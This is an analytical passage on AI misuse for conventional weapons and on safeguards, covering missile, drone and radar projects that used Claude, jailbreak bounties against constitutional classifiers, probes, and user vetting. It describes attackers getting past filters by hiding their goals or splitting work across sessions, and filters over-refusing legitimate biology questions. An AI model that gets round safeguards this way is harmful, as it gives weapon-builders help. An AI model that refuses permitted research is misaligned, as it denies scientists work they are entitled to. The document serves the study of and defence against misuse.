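Anthropic couldn't show that anyone in its biological cases wanted a weapon, but the people who used Claude to work on missiles and attack drones almost certainly did. Even so, their individual requests were often harder to recognise as dangerous than a question about a virus.

### Ordinary work

Much of the work behind a conventional weapon is ordinary software, engineering or purchasing. A program that holds a small aircraft steady in the wind does the same job whether the aircraft carries a camera or a bomb. This makes flight software harder to filter than biology, where a filter can look for the limited number of organisms known as weapons. Misuse is even harder to spot in purchasing, which Anthropic calls particularly challenging to catch because a request for a price or a list of suppliers seems mundane by itself.

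Users can make misuse harder to stop by dividing up the work. In a case that involved malware, not weapons, Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian user, but the safeguards worked less well when the user broke the work into small jobs and spread them over later sessions.

In the past, governments, United Nations panels and outside investigators uncovered weapons programmes by piecing together evidence from recovered hardware and public sources, but an AI company can sometimes see the work as it happens.

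### The six cases

Anthropic described six conventional-weapons cases in its threat report of 10 September 2026 (the date is from The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*). In four cases, people used Claude to develop a weapon system or its software. In the other two, they used it for purchasing or intelligence gathering, which weapons programmes depend on.

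| Who | Kind of work | Aim | How far it got |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cell in northern Yemen | Development | A guided rocket and two missile programmes | Test-fired a rocket, apparently without success |
| Probable freelancers in Russia | Development | A swarm of self-directing attack drones | Simulation, with code running on real circuit boards |
| A user in China, probably linked to a defence manufacturer | Development | A system to intercept torpedoes | A specification, a long proposal and some software |
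| A military researcher in China | Development | Software for jamming radar and attacking air defences | Twelve versions of the software |
| A procurement manager in Moscow | Procurement | Goods with civilian and military uses | Tender documents and messages to suppliers |
| A defence intelligence writer in China | Intelligence | Information on microwave weapons and their suppliers | Briefings for senior officials |

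Anthropic banned the accounts it could link to each case. It doesn't report that any of this work has produced a weapon in use.

### The missile builders in Yemen

The Yemeni cell had three programmes: a guided rocket, a ballistic missile with a stated range goal of more than 2,000 kilometres, and a set of missile variants. One variant was a hypersonic glide vehicle, which travels at more than five times the speed of sound and can manoeuvre in flight.

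Anthropic doesn't name the group. Iran-backed Houthi rebels control northern Yemen, according to Associated Press' *Users in Houthi-Held Yemen Tried to Develop Advanced Weapons With AI* (2026). JNS's *Anthropic reveals Yemenis vibecoding ballistic missile guidance* infers from the planned range that the group was probably Houthi. That's a reasonable guess. The Houthis have already fired ballistic missiles at Israel, so if the guess is right, the cell belonged to a movement with a working missile force.

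The cell used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to write and test the software that steers a flying vehicle. Its members ran several copies of Claude at once, assigning one to write code, another to do research and a third to review the first one's code.

The JNS headline uses the word "vibecoding", which means getting a model to write software without knowing how to program. The word may mislead here, because the Yemenis, though possibly poor programmers, knew how to work with their weapons hardware and weren't beginners with a chatbot.

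Claude's safeguards blocked many of the cell's requests, but not all. The cell hid its goals and which products the software was for. As with the virologists' platform, this deception may count as a jailbreak, though a much more ordinary one than the tricks researchers study.

The cell test-fired a guided rocket. The test appears to have failed, because within hours the users returned to Claude for help working out what had gone wrong. Anthropic has no evidence that they fielded a working weapon.

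Rockets often fail in testing, and the fault may have had nothing to do with the software, so the failure does not show that Claude's help was worthless. The cell's quick return suggests that its members found the model useful. It is unclear how much it helped them, since they were building partly on free, publicly available software and nobody knows what they would have achieved without Claude.

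The Yemen cell still had its offline simulation tools after Anthropic's ban, and these need neither Claude nor commercial engineering software. Anthropic's claim that its bans in the development cases "shut down the whole operation" is therefore too strong for Yemen. A ban stops users from getting more help, but they can still use, copy and improve any program they have finished. Providers can limit what users keep by detecting such projects earlier.

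### Drones, torpedoes and radar

The Russian freelancers began their drone project in mid-May 2026. They designed the swarm so that software on board could choose targets, including people, and order detonation without human approval. They trained the target recognition on footage of fighting in Ukraine, sorted into "enemy" and "friendly", and repeatedly used a point in the Donetsk region for demonstration strikes.

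The group claimed to have funding from the Russian defence ministry and two state technology funds, but Anthropic couldn't verify this. Anthropic doesn't consider them a state body, though it thinks they had ties to a regional university. They ran tests on real electronics, but Anthropic doesn't describe a swarm that flew.

In the torpedo case, the user mainly used Claude to draft a technical proposal of more than 200 pages, hoping to win approval from a Chinese defence manufacturer. Claude criticised each draft in the role of a hostile expert, and the user then revised it. Claude also helped write parts of the control software. The user claimed to represent a manufacturer in the US defence sector, but Anthropic believes the intended customer was the Chinese navy.

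This case is far from the usual picture of misuse, because the system was meant to protect ships from torpedoes and much of what Claude did was speed up paperwork and review that a defence company would have done anyway. This use still breaks Anthropic's rules, which forbid designing or developing weapons with Claude.

The other Chinese developer had links to research institutions, including the army's Academy of Military Sciences, and used Claude to build about 16 software modules that estimate what an opponent's radars can detect, how well jamming would work and which targets to suppress first. Partway through, the developer changed the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan, including air bases, missile batteries and a command bunker. The work clearly had a military purpose, but it isn't evidence of a planned attack, because armed forces also simulate wars that they never fight. The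 developer had also connected the software to a model on an internal network, so some of the work could presumably continue after the ban.

### Buying and intelligence gathering

The procurement manager worked at a design bureau in Moscow and used Claude to look for magnetic sensors, solar-cell material, oxygen systems for aircrews and encryption equipment. Some orders were for Russian government or defence customers, but Anthropic couldn't identify the final customer for others. The account was also used for work related to a contract to build a hospital for a National Guard unit.

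The user's emails to suppliers hid who would receive the goods, and an investigator who read only those would have seen a buyer asking for prices. But the user's briefings to a director described the purchases as a way around European trade controls. Anthropic could read both because the user wrote both with Claude.

In the last of the six cases, the user led a team of three and used Claude over dozens of sessions to study weapons that disable drones with microwaves. The team worked from public information and tried to identify the supplier of a particular component. One result was a 23-page report on another country's programmes, written for leaders. Intelligence staff have long done such work by hand, so the team probably gained speed and volume.

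A seventh case could easily have been included in this group, but Anthropic classified it as surveillance. An Iran-linked user had Claude collect public data on US naval forces and turn it into recommendations for targeting them. Nobody in that case designed a weapon, but for someone who already has missiles, knowing where the ships are may be more useful than another design.

### Las Vegas and Palm Springs

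The evidence about lone attackers comes mostly from police and prosecutors, who can examine phones and chat records after an attack.

On 1 January 2025 Matthew Livelsberger, a US Army Special Forces soldier, shot himself in a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump International Hotel in Las Vegas, just before the fireworks he had packed into it exploded. According to CBS News' *Tesla Cybertruck bomber used ChatGPT to plan Las Vegas attack, police say*, he had used ChatGPT to look into how much explosive he would need, where to buy fireworks and how to buy a phone without identifying himself. Sheriff Kevin McMahill called it the first incident he knew of on US soil in which ChatGPT helped someone "build a particular device". OpenAI said the chatbot had given information already public online and had warned against harmful or illegal activities.

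The questions police described were more about quantities and shopping than construction, and a search engine could probably have answered many of them. Livelsberger, a Special Forces soldier, may also have needed less advice than most people. Officials weren't sure what set off the explosion and thought it might have been the flash from his gun. Experts disagreed over whether ChatGPT's part in the attack was a cause for concern, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Was AI a catalyst in the Cybertruck explosion?* (2025).

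Fortune (2025) reported that the explosion slightly injured seven people and did almost no damage to the hotel. The limited harm does not show how good the chatbot's answers were, because McMahill thought that Livelsberger had planned something worse and that the vehicle's steel sides had absorbed much of the force.

On 17 May 2025, Guy Edward Bartkus detonated a car bomb at a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing himself, injuring others and wrecking the building. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Washington State Man Arrested on Federal Charges Alleging He Provided Material Support*, prosecutors allege that Bartkus used an AI chat application in January to research how to make powerful explosions. They cite records from the application but don't name it or report its answers.

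Bartkus also seems to have had human help. Prosecutors allege that Daniel Park, who shared his belief that people should not be born, shipped him large quantities of chemicals for explosives, then stayed at his house for two weeks and ran experiments with him in a garage. *Seattle man charged with supplying explosive chemicals to bomber* (Ding, Tucker and Offenhartz, 2025) reports that they had met in fringe online forums. These claims come from a criminal complaint and are not court findings. If they are true, Bartkus had a supplier, a partner and almost four months between the chatbot research and the attack. The chatbot may have helped him at the start, but it seems unlikely to have mattered as much as these other factors.

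A possible later case involves a "doomsday prepper" whose apartment police raided, forcing the evacuation of 80 properties. Talker News' *Is ChatGPT to blame for doomsday dude building a bomb?* (2026) raises the possibility in its headline, but that isn't enough to count the case as a chatbot-assisted plot.

More cases are likely to turn up, if only because people now ask chatbots about almost everything. Detectives will increasingly find incriminating chats on suspects' computers, as they have found incriminating searches. A chat can be good evidence of a suspect's intent without showing that the chatbot made any difference.

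### What a chatbot could have supplied

The GAO's covert test suggests that a bomber could get considerably more from a chatbot than police have described so far. According to Cybernews' *Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours*, Kevin Walsh of the GAO said that a bomb squad commander had reviewed one of the designs and confirmed it would detonate. Walsh also said that the two chatbots that produced bomb plans had made nothing up. The plans for attacking the electrical grid were less reliable. WFTV reports that investigators who visited the sites found roads in the wrong place in one plan and high walls that would have hidden the targets in another.

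MeriTalk reports that the investigators assembled the plans themselves, drawing on outside sources and their own experience as well as the chatbots. An attacker without that experience might have ended up with a worse plan. Walsh also pointed out that AI can't go out and buy supplies for an attacker.

Another test, conducted in November and December 2025, covered more chatbots. Testers posed as users planning school shootings, assassinations or bombings, and the chatbots gave "actionable assistance" about 75% of the time, according to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*. The figure combines all three kinds of attack, so it does not measure how often chatbots help with explosives.

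### Simulated drones

Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026), which came out on the same day as the six cases, includes tests of how well models can locate people. Claude Mythos Preview, working without tools, estimated where 6,000 outdoor photographs had been taken with a median error of 37 kilometres. Champion players of GeoGuessr, a game about recognising places, had a median error of 151 kilometres on a similar task with different pictures. Models also estimated where people lived from a week of their Twitter posts. The best model had a median error of about 20 kilometres, which is close enough to identify a city but not a house.

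The other tests concerned weapons. Each model wrote software for a simulated small drone, launched it and revised the code based on where the drone had missed. In the main test, the drone had to hit a vehicle. Each model had 12 launches per run and five runs in each of nine settings, or 540 launches in all.

| Model | Hits on a parked, conspicuous vehicle | Hits on a vehicle at road speed | Hits across all nine settings |
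|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 80% | 47% | 20% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 70% | 20% | 13% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 53% | 17% | 10% |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 15% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5% | 0% | 0.7% |

The percentages include early launches, when the models were still correcting errors, so they understate how well the final programs worked. None of the models' programs could reliably hit a vehicle that was camouflaged, took evasive action or stood among decoys.

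A second test, dropping a weight within five metres of a stationary target, was easy for nearly all the models, and even Kimi K3 succeeded on 83% of flights. With a moving target and gusting wind, Opus 5 succeeded on 28% of flights and no other model on more than 7%. In the third test, the drone had to reach a destination with unreliable satellite navigation. Opus 5 got within five metres on about a third of flights when the signal disappeared, but every model failed in the hardest setting, where the simulation fed the drone false positions.

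Anthropic regards these results as a minimum, because a real engineer could search the internet, read the test data and correct the model's mistakes. That's plausible for a skilled engineer, but the simulation leaves out much of what goes wrong with real equipment, and its simplified camera images made some parts of the task easier and others harder. Anthropic replies that it has already found real users "successfully using models for this kind of work". "Successfully" should be read with some care, because the only live weapon test in Anthropic's six cases apparently failed.

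The tests don't measure uplift either, because they compare models with each other and not with engineers doing the same job without AI. An 80% hit rate in the easiest setting shows that Opus 5 can write this kind of program. It doesn't show whether the model would save an experienced team a month or let a beginner make something they otherwise couldn't.

### Who gains more

Anthropic expects two kinds of actors to benefit, small groups that lack expertise and states that have too few experts. It adds that many of them will still struggle to get the materials they need.

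The known cases suggest that organised engineers currently get more out of the models than Livelsberger and Bartkus did. Engineers have hardware to run the software on, can test it, and can tell a useful answer from a bad one. A model that writes code does part of their job. As far as anyone has reported, Livelsberger and Bartkus got information and still had to find the materials and do the building themselves.

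This comparison is shaky because the evidence comes from different sources. Anthropic picked its cases for being notable, and it could read months of work. Police learn about a lone attacker's chats mainly after an attack or an arrest, and they publish only a few details. Someone who gave up because a chatbot refused, or because its advice was wrong, would probably never appear in the records. A lone attacker also doesn't need a large gain from AI to do serious harm, since a crude bomb in a crowded place takes far less engineering than a guided missile.

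The Yemeni cell comes closest of anyone in the public record to meeting all four premises of the argument about public access. It got past some of the safeguards, received working help, had the hardware and was plainly building weapons. It is unknown how much longer the same people would have taken with human programmers or another model. If Kimi K3's poor results in the drone tests are any guide, an open-weight model would have been an inferior substitute for Claude in 2026, so losing access may have hindered the cell even though it kept its tools.

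## Filters that block dangerous questions and answers

In Anthropic's biological cases, a classifier blocked the chikungunya grant application but let the orthopoxvirus one through. Developers now depend on such filters because jailbreaks often get past a model's refusal training. If the filters work well, the argument that public access to AI models raises the risk of weapons is much weaker.

### From written rules to a working filter

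Developers train a language model to recognise dangerous exchanges, because a list of forbidden words would miss anyone who used a different word. The training requires many examples, and real ones are rare, so developers use other models to generate more.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic builds these filters. The developer first writes a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language about what the filter should allow and block. The constitution for chemical weapons allows explanations of high-school chemistry and lists of common medicines, but forbids help with acquiring restricted chemicals or producing them on a larger scale. Without the rules about harmless content, the filter tends to block too much of the subject.

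A model with no safety training then writes questions on the topics in the constitution, along with harmless and harmful answers. Other programs translate and reword these examples, and rewrite some in the style of known jailbreaks. This is meant to cover unusual forms of a request, where a model's own refusal training tends to fail. Anthropic also adds ordinary harmless texts from contractors.

Finally, Anthropic trains a language model on all these examples to classify text as harmful or harmless. The 2025 system had two such classifiers. The input classifier checked the user's text, and the output classifier checked the answer as the model wrote it. After each token (a word or part of a word), the output classifier estimated the probability that the complete answer would be harmful. If the estimate rose above a set threshold, the system cut the answer off.

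Lowering the filter's threshold blocks more dangerous answers but also more harmless ones. If a new threat appears, the developer can update the constitution, generate new examples and retrain the filter without changing the main model.

### The first classifiers and the people who attacked them

Anthropic tested a prototype with a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to find security faults. It offered up to $15,000 to anyone who found a single jailbreak that made Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer ten forbidden questions. Of the 405 people it invited, 183 actively took part. Sharma and colleagues estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours on it, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417, and so claim only "over 3,000".

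None of the 113 reports had successful answers to all ten questions. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail that an unguarded model gave, and nine reports met this standard for more than six questions. Some testers had exploited the automatic grading, for example with very long answers that earned points through volume, so their results would probably have been less useful to a weapon-maker than the scores suggest. When the researchers required full detail, the best tester got only six answers across all attempts combined.

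One report that first looked like a universal jailbreak depended on a software error, which let the answer continue for up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged it. Even a good classifier therefore needs surrounding software that stops the answer in time.

The bigger problem was that this prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat site. A filter that blocks that much is bound to stop many jailbreaks, but no company could sell a model that refused so often.

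Anthropic then built a more selective version and tested it with 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 86% of the prompts worked on Claude without the classifiers and 4.4% worked with them. In a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals. They also increased the computing power needed to run the model by 23.7%.

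The 3,000 hours and the 0.38% are results for different systems. The people in the bounty attacked the prototype that refused 44% of traffic, while the 0.38% is for the later version, which covered only chemical weapons. When Sharma and colleagues applied the improved method to the prototype's wider set of rules, the resulting system refused about 1.74% of ordinary traffic.

In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to spend a week trying to get a guarded version of Claude to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic counted 339 participants and about 3,700 hours of effort. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one of them with what Anthropic accepted as a universal jailbreak. The company paid the four a total of $55,000.

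A real attack would be harder in some ways. An automatic grader told the participants whether each answer was good enough, while a weapon-maker would have to test the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas on a live service it could investigate repeat offenders and fix faults. But a real attacker could take longer than a week and would have good reason to keep a successful jailbreak secret. The challenge suggests that the 2025 classifiers could stop most people, but not a skilled person with a few days to work on it.

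### Reading the question and answer together

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that attackers found ways to make the question and the answer each look harmless on its own. This worked against the old design because each classifier checked only part of the exchange. Anthropic therefore replaced the pair with a single "exchange classifier", which checks the answer as the model writes it, together with the question.

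This made the filter about 50% more expensive to run. To reduce the cost, Anthropic built a two-stage system in which a small classifier screens everything and passes doubtful exchanges, about 10% of the total, to a stronger one. The small classifier can flag too many exchanges because it never refuses anyone by itself. With newer models and more efficient software, this system cost less than a fifth as much as the exchange classifier.

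The last step was to replace the small classifier with a probe. As a language model reads and writes, it computes a huge number of intermediate values, called activations. These tend to form different patterns when the exchange is dangerous. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability.

The probe uses activations that the model already computes, so it adds almost no computation. For one mid-sized open-weight model, Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while even a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion. The system averages the probe's scores over neighbouring tokens so that it doesn't block a harmless answer because of one odd word.

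In the finished system, the probe screens every exchange and sends about 5.5% of them to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. For those exchanges, the system combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The combination works better than either part alone because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes. Anthropic also argues that attackers will find a model's internal activity much harder to manipulate than its visible answer. That's plausible, but the red teaming can't confirm it because the tests covered the system as a whole.

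Anthropic paid testers to attack each version. A fault counted as serious if testers could use it to get answers to more than five of eight questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Computing cost (old pair = 100) | Serious faults found | Attempts by testers | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
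| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage system | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

Cunningham and colleagues emphasize that the finished system costs about one-fortieth as much as the exchange classifier. It costs about one twenty-ninth as much as the old pair. Anthropic estimates that it adds roughly 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4, so cost is no longer a strong reason to leave a model without filters.

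Anthropic measured the 0.05% refusal rate by running the system in the background on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month, starting in December 2025. Anthropic presents this as an 87% drop from the original 0.38%. But the old pair in the table, Anthropic's updated version of the first design, refused only 0.073%. Most of the improvement therefore came before the new design, and the finished system refuses slightly more than either of the two before it.

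The evidence on security is encouraging but weaker than the number of attempts suggests. Testers found one serious fault in 198,000 attempts. At the old pair's rate of 13 in 695,000, the expected number is about four, so the improvement could be partly luck. In about 1,700 hours, nobody got all eight questions answered as fully as an undefended model would.

Expert testers outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for Anthropic's deployed two-stage system, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools. So an unclaimed bounty doesn't prove that nobody can break a filter.

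Anthropic concedes that it is "likely impossible to completely prevent universal jailbreaks". It aims to make them so slow and costly to find that it can detect them before anyone uses them on a large scale. Before launching Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the company offered a bounty for getting past the model's filters against cyberattacks, and testers found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, made progress towards one in a short trial.

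### Do probes keep up with larger models?

A developer has to train a new probe for every new model, and until recently nobody could predict how well it would work. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, published in October, Wu and Wei (2026) trained probes on 20 open-weight models of different sizes, using between 32 and a million labelled examples. The six tasks included recognising harmful requests, jailbreaks and prompt injections. They measured error as the chance that a probe scores a harmless example higher than a harmful one, so guessing has an error of 0.5.

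The error fell steadily as the models got larger. In the task that they analysed most closely, which was to tell true statements from false ones, the lowest error for one family of models followed this formula, where N is the number of parameters in billions:

error = 0.15 × N^−0.22

Each doubling in model size cuts the error by about 14%. The error fell from 0.18 for the smallest model, with half a billion parameters, to 0.056 for the largest, with 72 billion. Large models also needed far fewer examples. The smallest needed 8,200 to get halfway from guessing to its best possible result, and the largest needed 240.

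This is good for safety because the models most able to help a weapon-maker should also be the easiest to monitor with probes. But an error rate of this kind covers all possible thresholds, and a filter for millions of users needs a threshold that blocks hardly anyone by mistake. The models Wu and Wei tested had also only been through pre-training, and were not finished products with filters.

### What other developers use

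Google has also worked on probes. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, published in January 2026, describes experiments on Gemini 2.5 Flash with probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes were effective and needed little compute, but the paper reports that those trained on short texts did not work well on long ones. This weakness matters because dangerous help can build up over a very long conversation, as it did in the 54-page session that Klempner described.

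OpenAI uses two stages, according to Cunningham and colleagues. A fast classifier decides whether an exchange is about biology, and if it is, a second classifier that uses more computation examines it. Anthropic's first stage looks for signs of danger instead of a topic. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the company treats all three models in that family, including the cheapest, as High in biological and chemical risk, and that it adapted the safeguards to each one. If those safeguards work, they should address the problem NBC News found in 2025, when ChatGPT's smaller fallback model was much easier to jailbreak than its main one.

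Outsiders can see some of these changes without knowing how a filter works. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* tracked for three months how often models refused dangerous biology questions. Refusals by Gemini 3.1 Pro rose by almost 30% after Google added a check at the API level, and it still answered harmless questions as often as before. GPT-5.5 Pro and Grok 4.20 refused fewer dangerous questions than they had at the start. A test of a model's safeguards can therefore go out of date even if the model's name stays the same.

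### Why most blocks are mistakes

Even a very accurate filter mostly blocks harmless exchanges, because dangerous ones are so rare. As an invented example, suppose that a service handles ten million exchanges, of which 100 are dangerous. The filter blocks 95 of these, but it also wrongly blocks 0.05% of the rest, which is about 5,000. Only about one in 54 of the blocked exchanges is dangerous.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If the filter wrongly blocked 0.38% of harmless exchanges, only about one block in 400 would stop a dangerous exchange. At the original error rate, but with 1,000 dangerous exchanges instead of 100, about one block in six would.

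A single block is weak evidence against a user. A company that banned everyone its filter blocked would ban about 53 harmless people for each dangerous one. The chikungunya block was useful because Anthropic's investigators followed it up and found much more.

The filter could still be useful. The 5,000 people it wrongly blocked may have lost a few minutes each, while any of the 95 dangerous exchanges might have contributed to an attack. Whether the filter is worth using depends on how much wrong blocks disrupt people's work, and the average rate of 0.05% is a poor guide to that because the blocks don't fall evenly. Hardly any of them will affect someone who wants help with a poem or a spreadsheet. If biology made up 1% of the traffic in the example and all the wrong blocks fell there, the filter would stop 5% of harmless biology exchanges. A biologist who sent 20 harmless messages a day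 would be blocked about once a day.

### What scientists complain about

Fable 5 made this problem much worse. Anthropic launched the model with filters that covered most requests about biology and chemistry. When a request triggered a filter in one of Anthropic's apps, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead. API users got a refusal unless they had arranged for another model to take over, according to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*. Just under 5% of sessions triggered a filter, counting the filters for hacking. This is clearly a big increase from the earlier 0.05% of exchanges, though the figures aren't directly comparable because a session may contain many exchanges.

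Anthropic made this increase deliberately, because it was no longer sure that the narrow range of questions about biological weapons it had been blocking was enough. It worried about well-funded groups doing dangerous research, and about models that had become better at practical scientific work.

Biologists were unhappy with the result. In Cremieux's *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone*, a June 2026 guest post, an anonymous biologist warned that if every new model had Fable 5's filters, people wouldn't be able to ask about their own health or undergraduate coursework. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* quotes Patrick Boyle of American Wetware, who used the leading models for bioengineering in May, before Fable 5 came out, and called his daily experience with them "one of frustration".

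bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026) gives a concrete example from September. A molecular biologist, Joshua Quick, asked several models to research a laboratory method for breaking open human cells in patient samples, which makes it easier to identify any microbes present. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. Claude Opus 5 and four leading open-weight models all answered, and Quick gave the best answers, from Kimi K3 and a DeepSeek model, 85%. He gave Opus 5 75%. The DeepSeek answer cost five cents and took less than four minutes.

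This was only one question, and its writer also graded the answers. But the question was plainly useful to medicine, and refusing it did nothing for security if free models could answer it equally well. The author also found the filters erratic. Opus refused to explain the structure of DNA in the same week that it freely discussed the genetics of dangerous viruses. The problem seems to be poor detection of dangerous questions more than excessive caution.

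### How common is over-refusal?

Test results partly support both the scientists and the developers. *RefusalBench*, by Brkic, Weidener and Jovanovic, tested 19 leading models on the same 141 biology prompts in May 2026. Each set of three prompts described the same kind of task, with one harmless, one borderline and one dual-use version. The models' refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%.

A developer may want its model to refuse the dual-use prompts and perhaps the borderline ones, so a high refusal rate isn't necessarily over-refusal. But those prompts make up only two-thirds of the total, so a model that refused 94.6% of all the prompts must have refused more than 80% of the harmless ones. At the other extreme, three models failed to refuse even some of an extra set of prompts that Brkic and colleagues had written to be refused. Developers seem to differ greatly in which prompts they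 want refused, or in how well they get their models to comply.

SecureBio tested 52 models on 542 questions written by biologists with doctorates, and concluded that over-refusal is a problem in only a minority of them. Nearly every model answered nearly all of the harmless questions, and the most cautious answered 75%. The harmless questions that cautious models refused were mostly close to dangerous subjects, so the models had misjudged difficult cases rather than rejected biology in general. Far more models made the opposite mistake of answering questions they should have refused.

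These findings don't disprove the scientists' complaints. SecureBio doesn't mention Fable 5 in its account, and a filter can treat a short question differently from a long research task with many files. Working biologists also spend more of their time than students do on topics close to those the filters block. A virologist may be blocked every day even if a doctor asking about a common illness never is.

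SecureBio found that Gemini became safer without refusing more harmless questions. Some over-refusal therefore comes from poor filters, which developers can improve without making models less safe.

### Narrowing the filter on Fable 5

On 7 August 2026 Anthropic announced that it had revised the biology classifier for Fable 5. It had rewritten the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, asked experts inside and outside the company to comment on the changes, and retrained the classifier on new examples. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model fell by about 85% in the company's tests. People could now get help understanding laboratory results, discussing symptoms or learning biology, which suggests that the anonymous biologist had described the original filter fairly.

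Anthropic acknowledges that it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology blocked and knew this would annoy legitimate users. It argues that the alternative was to delay the model for everyone by weeks or months while it improved the classifier. Most users don't ask about biology, so they gained from the earlier release. Biologists who were blocked could still use Opus, which was better than getting no answer.

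It's a reasonable defence, though it assumes that the company had to release the model quickly. Anthropic checked that the new classifier would still "generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research, but its announcement doesn't report how many dangerous requests the old and new versions missed. Without those numbers, outsiders can't tell whether the filter became more accurate or just more permissive.

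Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, from September, reports 60% fewer false positives from the filters against hacking, partly because the company now lets the model look for software vulnerabilities. In the model's system card, Anthropic defines a false positive as a use that the classifier is "not intended to block", and says it will keep blocking some harmless uses as a precaution. By that definition, a harmless request that Anthropic blocks on purpose isn't a false positive, so fewer false positives doesn't necessarily mean fewer refusals.

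In biology, Fable 5 still passed questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model after the August change. Anthropic admitted that this made Fable 5 unsuitable for professional research or drug development. Fable 5.2 still blocked most biology research tasks in November.

Better rules may not solve this last part of the problem. As with the venom and toxin research, a filter that checks only the text can't distinguish a scientist from an attacker, so the provider has to know something about who is asking.

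## Accounts, monitoring and vetted access

A vaccine researcher and someone in a weapons programme can send a model the same technical question. In August 2026, Anthropic gave two examples to explain why harmful and harmless requests in biology look so alike. Scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating the parts of a snake's venom that make blood pressure crash. Researchers making a live vaccine have to grow the germ that it protects against.

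Anthropic argues in its September misuse report that classifiers can't reliably detect intent in biological work, and that models can now help with complex science. It says providers therefore have to learn about intent in other ways, by checking the user's account and institution and by keeping records of past exchanges. Anthropic concludes that the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological help is trusted access, which gives vetted users capabilities that the public doesn't get.

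### How good is the argument?

Medicine and weapons research overlap only partly. Anthropic's example of a plainly dangerous request is one about loading a biological product into a device that would spread it. A filter can block such requests for everybody, and Anthropic wants to keep these filters even in a system with vetted users.

The claim about classifiers is right for the hardest subjects, such as virology and toxicology, but too broad for biology as a whole. When Anthropic revised Fable 5's filter in August, it kept those subjects blocked but let through most of the biology requests that the filter had been blocking, so these requests were fairly easy to separate from dangerous work. A provider can also learn more from text by reading more of it. The Moscow procurement manager's briefings revealed what the emails to suppliers hid, and Anthropic noticed this without needing to know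 the user's name.

In August, Anthropic wrote that its Fable 5 model could provide significant uplift to a malicious actor, including capabilities they couldn't find anywhere else. In September it said only that it could no longer rule out that today's models could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research. The September statement fits the public evidence better, since nobody has published a laboratory trial of trained scientists using these models. It is still a reasonable ground for caution, because proof may come too late.

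The argument's weakest assumption is that vetting can identify dangerous users. The bird-flu researcher worked in what Anthropic calls a credible institutional context. Most Soviet Biopreparat scientists didn't know what their work was for, so they could have honestly signed a statement that it was peaceful. A check on institutions should keep out a lone attacker who has no laboratory, but a weapons programme inside a real research institute could pass it. A provider has to exclude whole countries to keep state programmes out.

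Vetting users probably makes it safer to offer advanced help, but calling it "the only safe way" overstates how safe it is. Offering no advanced help would be safer still, but would also take that help away from people looking for medicines.

### Checking who is behind an account

The simplest check is to ask users to prove their identity. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says this makes people accountable and may deter some of them, but others can pass with a stolen identity. It also shuts out people with good reasons to stay anonymous. A payment card also ties an account to a person or company, unless the card is stolen. According to Anthropic, services that resell access to Claude have opened thousands of accounts using false identities and fake or stolen cards.

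Regional blocks compare a user's apparent location with a list of countries. People can disguise their location with a VPN, an ordinary privacy tool that routes their traffic through a server elsewhere. The Frontier Model Forum adds that lists of sanctioned countries often don't match the actual threats. Anthropic's block didn't stop the users in its five biological cases, but it gave the company a clear reason to ban the venom and toxin researchers.

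Investigators also look for links between accounts, such as the internet connections that the orthopoxvirus applicant's reseller shared with banned accounts. Some links are very weak evidence. In two cases of Chinese state surveillance, Anthropic noticed that the users' traffic came from the same commercial VPN server, but many unrelated customers may share such a server.

A provider can look for patterns across many exchanges. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of repeated attempts to get sensitive information over time, when no single request would set off a filter. At Google DeepMind, a team under Dawn Bloxwich investigates suspicious activity across the company's models, according to *Artificial intelligence* in the Irish Times (2026). It is hard to decide what counts as suspicious, because someone who asks about a dangerous virus every day for a month may be planning an attack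 but is much more likely to be a virologist.

The Frontier Model Forum lists an experimental proposal to secretly slow the model down for suspicious users or give them useless or wrong answers. An attacker would then waste time instead of looking for a way around a refusal. But a legitimate scientist who was wrongly flagged could base an experiment on false information about a pathogen. Because of that risk, deliberately corrupting answers seems reckless, though slowing them down seems defensible.

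### Bans and warnings to other companies

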